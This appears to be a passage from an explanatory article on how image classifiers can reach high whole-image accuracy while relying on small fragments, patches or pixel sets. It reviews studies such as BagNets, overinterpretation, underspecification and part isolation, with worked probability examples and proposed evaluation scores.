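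For DINOv3, a transformer trained without labels, isolation raised part specificity from 0.019 to 0.070 on birds and from 0.036 to 0.266 on faces. Specificity rose for all seven networks that the researchers tested with and without isolation. The increase was probably smaller on birds because the traits of their parts are more correlated. A bird's head and wings often share colors, while wearing a hat is only weakly related to smiling.

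A chest X-ray classifier may appear to detect a lung disease when it has instead detected a tube that doctors inserted to treat it. Aniraj and colleagues tested a transformer trained on chest X-rays by checking whether the part that best predicted a finding overlapped with the area radiologists had marked. On average, the two overlapped in 53 percent of cases, and in 62 percent after isolation. For pneumothorax, or collapsed lung, the figure rose from 40 to 90 percent. However, all the reported values for that condition are multiples of 10 percent, so they may come from only about ten images.

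These results show what information the vectors contain, but a classifier might not use all of it. In *Keeping Parts Honest*, Tomczyk, Collyer-Hoar and Williams (2026) measured how much existing classifiers depend on leakage. They ran each region of a photograph through the transformer separately, deleting all other patches, and let the classifier combine the results as usual. They also retrained the last layers on isolated regions.

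The table shows accuracy on CUB, a collection of photographs of 200 bird species. The first five models explain their answers through object parts or typical image regions. One of these models has no name of its own and is identified by its developers, Zhu and colleagues. SOP already processes groups of features separately.

| Model | Normal | Regions isolated | Retrained with isolated regions |
|---|---|---|---|
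| PDiscoFormer | 88.8% | 55.9% | 85.1% |
| Zhu and colleagues | 89.2% | 56.6% | 80.3% |
| ProtoPNet | 82.9% | 42.6% | 54.3% |
| ProtoPFormer | 84.0% | 35.7% | 43.1% |
| ProtoViT | 82.5% | 0.7% | 15.4% |
| SOP | 80.5% | 75.5% | 87.9% |

The first four models lost 33 to 48 percentage points when their regions could no longer exchange information. ProtoViT fell almost to the 0.5 percent expected from guessing. Much of this drop came from its choice of regions, because it reached 44.8 percent when Tomczyk and colleagues gave it different ones. SOP lost only 5 points, as expected from its design.

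Part of each loss may come from the unfamiliar input rather than missing information, and retraining helps separate the two. PDiscoFormer recovered 29 of the 33 points it had lost, so its regions must contain most of the information needed for classification. ProtoPNet recovered only 12 of 40, which suggests that its regions contain much less of this information, or that retraining the last layers was not enough to extract it. But as with ROAR, a retrained network may use different evidence from the original.

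Isolation still differs from a fragment-only test because the classifier receives all its regions and combines their scores. The 55.9 percent for PDiscoFormer is therefore not its accuracy from a single head or wing.

Tomczyk and colleagues also altered the photographs, replacing the pixels of one part with a flat color, a blurred copy or noise, and measured how much evidence the model still assigned to that part. The five part-based models kept between 62 and 108 percent of the original amount. A scoring rule might assign some evidence even to a blank patch, so a leftover score alone doesn't prove leakage. The clearest evidence comes from two versions of the researchers' own model, IsoPartFormer. When a part was replaced with a flat color, the version with normal attention still assigned it 86 percent of the original evidence, while the version with isolated parts assigned it 6 percent.

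The isolated version of IsoPartFormer was nearly as accurate as the other version, at 91.9 percent compared with 92.6. It scores six large parts of the bird separately but also scores pairs of parts, so it can still use some relations between them. Without pair scores or fine-tuning, isolating the parts reduced accuracy by only 0.7 points, from 89.9 to 89.2 percent. A network can therefore classify these birds with high accuracy without depending on leakage. But training penalized IsoPartFormer whenever a part alone failed to identify the species, so its success is poor evidence that an ordinary transformer learns to use parts this way.

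## Can whole-image accuracy hide dependence on fragments?

Whole-image accuracy depends only on a classifier's answers, so two classifiers that give the same answers on complete images have the same accuracy, even if only one of them relies on fragments.

### Two classifiers with the same accuracy

Suppose the task is to tell X from Y, and half of the images show each. One fragment indicates the right class in 95 percent of images, and so does the arrangement of parts. A network that uses only the fragment and a network that uses only the arrangement will both have 95 percent accuracy.

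If the two cues fail independently, the networks give different answers on 95 of every 1,000 images. Comparing their answers image by image will show that they work differently. Comparing their accuracy won't, because each network is right on about half of the images where they disagree, which makes their overall accuracy about equal. If the cues always fail on the same images, the networks give identical answers, and no test with ordinary whole images can tell them apart.

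Altered images separate them easily. The figures below assume that gray areas and seams don't disrupt either network.

| Test images | Fragment network | Configuration network |
|---|---|---|
| Complete objects | 95% | 95% |
| Fragment alone | 95% | 50% |
| Fragment covered | 50% | 95% |
| Parts rearranged, fragment intact | 95% | 50% |
| Fragment swapped for one from the other class | 5% | 95% |

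A network that used both cues would be no more accurate than either of these. When the cues agree, it gives the same answer as the other two networks. When they disagree, each is equally likely to be right, so choosing between them is a guess, and the network's overall accuracy is still 95 percent. But its confidence can be more informative, since it is right 99.7 percent of the time when the cues agree. Training usually rewards well-placed confidence, so it somewhat favors learning both cues, but accuracy doesn't show whether a network has learned both.

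### When several fragments carry the same evidence

Now suppose a network uses five fragments and nothing else. Each fragment points to the right class 80 percent of the time, independently of the others, and the network takes a majority vote. It is right whenever at least three fragments are:

$$\sum_{k=3}^{5}\binom{5}{k}\,0.8^{k}\,0.2^{5-k}=0.942.$$

An experimenter covers the fragments one after another. The network ignores the covered ones and breaks ties at random.

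| Fragments visible | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| 5 | 94.2% |
| 4 | 89.6% |
| 3 | 89.6% |
| 2 | 80.0% |
| 1 | 80.0% |
| 0 | 50.0% |

Covering any one fragment lowers accuracy by only 4.6 points, but covering all five lowers it by 44.2. The losses from the five separate deletions add up to 23 points, about half of that. A single fragment's vote matters only when the other four are split two against two, which happens in 15 percent of images, and covering the fragment then changes the label about half of the time. By the usual test of necessity, each fragment is therefore unnecessary in about 92 percent of images, although the network has no evidence other than the five fragments.

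More redundancy makes the problem worse. If all five fragments always agreed, accuracy would be 80 percent whether one or all five were visible. Photographs often contain this kind of repetition. When Trędowicz and colleagues searched for the smallest part of an image that preserved a network's output, their method tended to select one or a few strawberries from a full basket, so covering those would leave many others visible.

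Measuring the network's scores as well as its labels solves part of the problem. In the voting example, covering a fragment always removes one vote, even if the label stays the same. But if a network behaves like a logical OR, covering one of two equally strong pieces of evidence can leave even the score unchanged. Jiang and colleagues compared transformers and CNNs and found this pattern in older CNNs and in transformers trained to imitate another network. They traced much of the difference between networks to normalization, a step that rescales the numbers inside a network. Networks that used batch normalization, which rescales with statistics from many training images, combined parts less than networks that used other forms of normalization.

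The more reliable remedy is to cover fragments in groups. An experimenter can test all 31 combinations of five fragments, but has to sample with 25 fragments, which have more than 33 million.

People also seem to use something like a majority vote when an image has lost its arrangement. In *Recognizing Jumbled Images*, Parikh cut photographs of scenes and objects into small blocks and shuffled them. Ten people labeled each jumbled image, and ten labeled each block by itself. A majority vote over the block labels predicted the label people gave the jumbled image about as well as people agreed with one another, and it also predicted many of their mistakes. Removing three-quarters of the blocks from outdoor scenes did not significantly reduce accuracy, so the evidence in the blocks was highly redundant. However, this test used only 160 images, selected because people labeled the jumbled versions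 consistently. People were also significantly more accurate on intact images, so they evidently use more than a vote when the arrangement is available.

### Networks that ignore arrangement

*Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet* (Brendel and Bethge, 2019) introduced BagNets, real networks that work in a similar way to the imaginary voting network. Funke and colleagues later used one of these networks, BagNet-33, in their search for minimal crops.

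A BagNet is a ResNet-50 in which 1-by-1 filters replace most of the 3-by-3 filters. A 1-by-1 filter doesn't combine neighboring positions, so each unit in the last convolutional layer sees only a small patch. The network scores every patch for each category and averages the scores. For an image with patches $p_1, \dots, p_N$, the score for category $c$ is

$$S_c=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}s_c(p_i).$$

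The formula doesn't contain the patches' positions. Brendel and Bethge point out that a picture of five unconnected wheels would give such a network more evidence for "bike" than an ordinary photograph of a bicycle.

The table gives the share of ImageNet photographs for which the right category was among the network's top five. It also shows how closely the BagNets' category scores correlated with those of VGG-16, an ordinary CNN. The paper plots the accuracy for 9-pixel patches but doesn't give the number.

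| Patch width | Share of image area | Top-five accuracy | Correlation with VGG-16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 pixels | 0.2% | – | 0.70 |
| 17 pixels | 0.6% | 80.5% | 0.79 |
| 33 pixels | 2.2% | 87.6% | 0.88 |

AlexNet, the CNN that started the modern use of deep networks for this task, had about the same accuracy as the 17-pixel BagNet. VGG-16 reached about 90 percent. Because a BagNet reached 87.6 percent using small patches, that accuracy is no evidence that a network uses the arrangement of an object's parts. Higher accuracy isn't proof either, because a better network might achieve more with small patches.

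The patches need not show the object. BagNets often identified the tench, a large fish, from fingers in front of a greenish background, because people in the photographs hold the fish up. This cue works well on ImageNet but would fail on a photograph of a tench in a river.

Brendel and Bethge also looked for signs that ordinary networks work the same way. They covered patches of an image separately and then together. In a BagNet, the separate effects on a category's score add up exactly to the joint effect, provided the patches are far enough apart. This was nearly true of VGG-16 for patches more than 30 pixels apart, but deeper and more accurate networks showed stronger interactions between patches.

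In another test, they covered the 100 small squares that BagNets rated most important, about 13 percent of the image. VGG-16's average confidence in its original label fell to between 0.15 and 0.19, depending on which BagNet chose the squares, while ResNet-152's fell only to between 0.37 and 0.39. Most of the standard heatmap methods they tried were worse than the BagNets at finding squares that mattered, even though these methods had access to the network's internals.

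This is good evidence that VGG-16 relied largely on local features. The correlation of 0.88 is weaker evidence, because any two fairly accurate networks will give high scores to many of the same categories. The results for deeper networks had already suggested that distant parts mattered more in those networks, and the later success of some transformers on visual anagrams supports this. But Burgert and colleagues found that some newer networks, namely ConvMixer and several EfficientNet and MobileNet models, still depended strongly on local shape.

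### Some test sets reward arrangement and others don't

If a network can reach high accuracy without using the arrangement of an object's parts, widening its receptive field should help little on some images and a lot on others. Farahat and colleagues tested this with their CNNs of different receptive-field sizes. They used ImageNet, about 37,000 photographs of animals, and about 75,000 hand-drawn sketches, which contain outlines but no surface texture.

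Accuracy rose with the size of the receptive field, but much more for sketches than for animal photographs. A wide receptive field doesn't prove that a network uses arrangement, because it might just collect more local evidence. To test this directly, the researchers froze a network with a small receptive field and trained a second network on its output. The second network could combine features from the whole image. They compared three versions:

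- In the intact version, features kept their positions.
- In the scrambled version, features were in the wrong positions, with the same rearrangement for every image.
- In the control version, the second network was equally deep but could not combine features from different positions.

When the features kept their original positions, the second network greatly raised accuracy on sketches if the original receptive fields were small. It helped much less on photographs. Scrambling the positions reduced the gain on sketches and eliminated it on both sets of photographs. The control network helped only slightly, so extra depth can't explain the gain. Evidently, CNNs can learn spatial relations and do so when the task requires them.

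The scrambled version contains all the original information, since a network that learned the fixed rearrangement could reverse it. The CNN's failure on this version therefore shows only that a network whose filters combine neighboring positions has trouble using relations between features that were neighbors before the scrambling.

Even for sketches, widening the original receptive fields beyond 47 pixels helped little, though a 47-pixel square covers about 4 percent of the image. Farahat and colleagues conclude that the networks used spatial relations to build medium-sized features, and found no evidence that they captured an object's global shape. This agrees with Ullman and colleagues' finding that fragments of intermediate size carry the most information.

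Whether whole-image accuracy can reveal dependence on fragments depends on the test set. A network that recognizes small pieces can score nearly as well on animal photographs as one that also relates the pieces to each other, but on sketches the gap is large. Average accuracy can also hide differences between categories. When features were scrambled during testing, the network with the smallest receptive field kept between 5 and 91 percent of its performance, depending on the category, among ImageNet categories it had recognized reliably before scrambling.

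### Labels from a few percent of the pixels

Accuracy can also hide dependence on evidence that no person would recognize. In *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies*, Carter, Jain and colleagues (2020) searched for small sets of pixels that were enough for a confident label. They define overinterpretation as a classifier finding strong evidence for a category in regions with no meaningful features.

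For the small images of CIFAR-10, the search starts with the complete image. At each step, it masks each remaining pixel in turn and permanently removes the one whose loss reduces the network's confidence least. The pixels that survive longest are the most useful to the network. On average, fewer than 5 percent of the 1,024 pixels, or about 50, were enough for 99 percent confidence. ImageNet photographs have too many pixels for this search, so a variant uses the network's gradients to remove many at once. With this variant, an Inception network needed an average of 9 percent of the image for 90 percent confidence.

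The table gives results for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, where guessing gives 10 percent.

| Training images | Test images | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | Complete | 95.2% |
| Complete | Selected 5% of pixels | 94.8% |
| Complete | Random 5% of pixels | 10.1% |
| Selected 5% of pixels | Selected 5% of pixels | 95.0% |
| Random 5% of pixels | Random 5% of pixels | 51.3% |

Four people averaged 19.2 percent accuracy when classifying 100 CIFAR-10 images from the selected 5 percent of pixels. People recognize about 94 percent of complete images from this collection. As in the searches for minimal crops, the pixels were selected using the networks, so the difference partly reflects the selection method.

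In many ImageNet examples, the selected pixels lay outside the object. For a pizza, they were mostly on the plate's edge and the table, and for a traffic light, they were in the sky. The researchers take this as a sign that the networks depend on the background, and warn that such networks may fail in new places.

The results show clearly that small sets of pixels can be sufficient for classification, but they are weaker evidence of what the networks rely on in complete images. There are more than 10⁸⁰ ways to choose 50 pixels from 1,024, and the search is designed to find a set that the network scores highly. Randomly chosen pixels are too easy a control because they haven't been selected by a similar search. As with minimal crops, a stronger control is to run the search for a category that isn't in the image, such as "ship" in a picture of a frog.

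Carter and colleagues trained new networks on the selected pixels to show that these contain real patterns in the data. But the original network's answer guided the selection in every image, so the positions of the selected pixels may reveal that answer. The new networks could then have reached 95 percent accuracy by learning to predict the label from those positions. An experimenter could check this by painting all the selected pixels the same color and training a network on their positions alone.

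The pixel sets were also specific to one network. Another ResNet-18, trained the same way from a different random start, labeled only 25.8 percent of the first network's selected sets correctly. Two networks with nearly the same accuracy can therefore respond to very different parts of the same images. These pixels are scattered, so they are not fragments in the usual sense, but connected fragments could also differ between networks.

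The size of a sufficient set does not reliably indicate whether the classifier labeled the image correctly. Carter and colleagues found larger sets for correctly classified images than for misclassified ones, while Kelly and colleagues found slightly smaller sets for correctly classified images. The studies used different networks and different rules for what counts as sufficient, and either difference might explain the disagreement.

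### Which parts are enough?

Sets of pixels are hard to interpret, but Rathore and Tadepalli (2025) translated them into named parts in *Generating Part-Based Global Explanations Via Correspondence*. They divided each image into small regions of similar pixels, then blurred some of them to find minimal sufficient sets of regions, using the same 90 percent rule as Shitole and colleagues. A program then matched the regions to parts that people had labeled in a few images, producing sets such as "head, wing and beak".

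To describe a whole category, the program chooses the set of parts that is sufficient in the most images, then the set that covers the most remaining images, and so on. The list might show that a network can recognize half of the bee-eater images from the head and body, and most of the rest from the wing and beak. Two networks with equal accuracy could have quite different lists. The part names are approximate, because the program matched 84 percent of regions to the right part on average.

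Rathore and Tadepalli also listed relations, such as "head above body". In one example, this relation covers 54 percent of images, while the set containing just the head and body covers 19 percent, because the relation also occurs in larger sets that include a tail or a wing. This doesn't show that the network uses the relation, since a bird's head is usually above its body and the relation will appear on the list even if the network ignores it. Testing whether the network uses it requires images with the head in the wrong place.

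### Equal accuracy, different behavior

The sufficient-set studies compare what different networks can use. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, instead trained 50 copies of the same network, ResNet-50, to test whether equal accuracy guarantees similar behavior on altered images. The copies differed only in the random numbers used during training.

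"Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning" calls a training procedure underspecified if it can produce many networks that do equally well on ordinary test images but have learned different things. The fragment and configuration networks are an extreme example. If the fragment predicted the label slightly better than the configuration, training for accuracy would instead favor the fragment.

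The table gives the average accuracy of the 50 networks and how much they varied.

| Test images | Average accuracy | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ImageNet | 75.9% | 0.1 points |
| Strongly pixelated | 19.7% | 2.4 points |
| Strongly altered contrast | 9.1% | 0.8 points |
| Strong motion blur | 10.0% | 0.7 points |
| Altered brightness | 60.7% | 0.3 points |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% | 0.2 points |

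ObjectNet is a collection of photographs of everyday objects in varied settings and positions. The networks' accuracy varied more than 20 times as much on pixelated images as on ordinary ones. Accuracy on ordinary images didn't reliably predict which networks would do well on pixelated ones, partly because the networks were almost equally accurate on ordinary images. The large variation on pixelated images is therefore the more convincing result.

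Even on ordinary photographs, two of these networks disagreed on an average of 16 percent of images, and on ObjectNet they disagreed on about half. A larger network trained on far more images also varied more on most of the altered images than on ordinary ones, so greater scale did not remove the problem.

None of these tests altered fragments specifically. The results show that networks with similar accuracy can behave differently, but not that some of the 50 networks relied on fragments and others on configuration. A fragment-only test on the same networks would show how much their reliance on fragments varies.

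Kelly and colleagues took the best network from each of five families and compared the smallest sets of pixels that preserved each network's label for an image. They scored overlap from 0, for sets that share no pixels, to 1, for identical sets. The average scores for correctly classified images ranged from 0.14 to 0.30. The best ConvNeXt and the EVA transformer both classified 89.4 percent of the labeled sample correctly, but their overlap was only 0.29.

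This may exaggerate how differently the networks work, because Kelly and colleagues compared only one set per network for each image. If two networks can each recognize a face from either eye, the method might select the left eye for one and the right eye for the other. The overlap would then be zero, even though the networks have the same abilities. Comparing all the sets found for each network would reduce this problem.

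### Would a harder test set expose the dependence?

One reply is that developers should just use more varied test images, including images of partly hidden objects. If a network depends on one fragment, its accuracy should fall when that fragment is hidden.

Whole-image accuracy can reveal dependence on a fragment if the test set often hides the fragment or puts it on the wrong kind of object. If the fragment is hidden in half of the images, the fragment network's accuracy falls from 95 to 72.5 percent, while the configuration network's stays at 95. If the task is to detect living people, a face classifier that relies on eyes might also make many errors on posters, mugs and dolls that have eyes.

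Covering parts of objects reveals dependence on fragments much less well if the covering is random. If the fragment is hidden in only 10 percent of images, the fragment network still scores 90.5 percent, and the small loss looks like the ordinary effect of harder pictures. Redundancy hides the dependence even more, since the voting network still scores 89.6 percent when one of the five fragments is covered in every image. A network that uses configuration might lose as much accuracy just because the covering object disrupts the configuration.

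Testing a network on new photographs of complete objects may not reveal whether it relies on fragments. If the photographs show the same fragments in new settings, a network that relies on those fragments can remain accurate. If accuracy falls, as it did sharply on ObjectNet, the fall alone doesn't show whether the cause was a missing fragment, an unusual viewpoint or a different background.

Training on partly hidden objects can also make the result harder to interpret. If a network trained this way classifies such objects accurately, it no longer needs any particular fragment, but it could still depend entirely on fragments as a group.

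Accuracy on harder test sets can still provide some evidence about dependence on fragments. Carter and colleagues randomly removed about a fifth of the pixels during both training and testing. This lowered a ResNet-18's accuracy on ordinary CIFAR-10 images from 95.2 to 94.2 percent, but raised its accuracy on blurred, noisy and otherwise altered images from 75.1 to 80.4 percent. The network also needed more pixels to label an image confidently. Higher accuracy on altered images therefore accompanied less dependence on tiny sets of pixels, but one such result doesn't make accuracy a reliable measure of that dependence.

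D'Amour and colleagues distinguish three kinds of test. A stratified test reports accuracy separately for groups of ordinary images, a shifted test uses a different collection of images, and a contrastive test compares each image with an altered version of itself. A harder test set is a shifted test and can show that a network fails under new conditions. Researchers can identify the cause of the failure with a contrastive test, such as a deletion test with a matched control region.

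### Scores to report with accuracy

Four scores would make whole-image accuracy much more informative about fragments.

| Score | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Accuracy on informative fragments alone, minus accuracy on matched controls | Whether informative fragments are sufficient |
| Accuracy lost by covering one informative fragment, minus the loss from covering a control region | How much the network needs that fragment |
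| The same difference for all informative fragments together | Dependence that redundancy would otherwise hide |
| Accuracy lost by rearranging the parts while keeping the fragments intact | How much the network needs the configuration |

Developers should report these scores for each category as well as overall, since networks can recognize a zebra and a water tower in different ways. They should also test several networks trained from different random starts, and report the change in the score for the correct category even when the predicted label stays the same. Choosing the most accurate network doesn't replace these tests, because Fel found that agreement with human importance maps fell as ImageNet accuracy rose.

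For networks without a prepared set of fragments, an automatic search can at least identify candidates. Kelly and Chockler's method finds both sufficient and necessary regions in about six seconds per image on a ResNet-50, so 1,000 photographs would take less than two hours. It also finds regions that reproduce the network's original confidence, which is a stricter standard than preserving the label.
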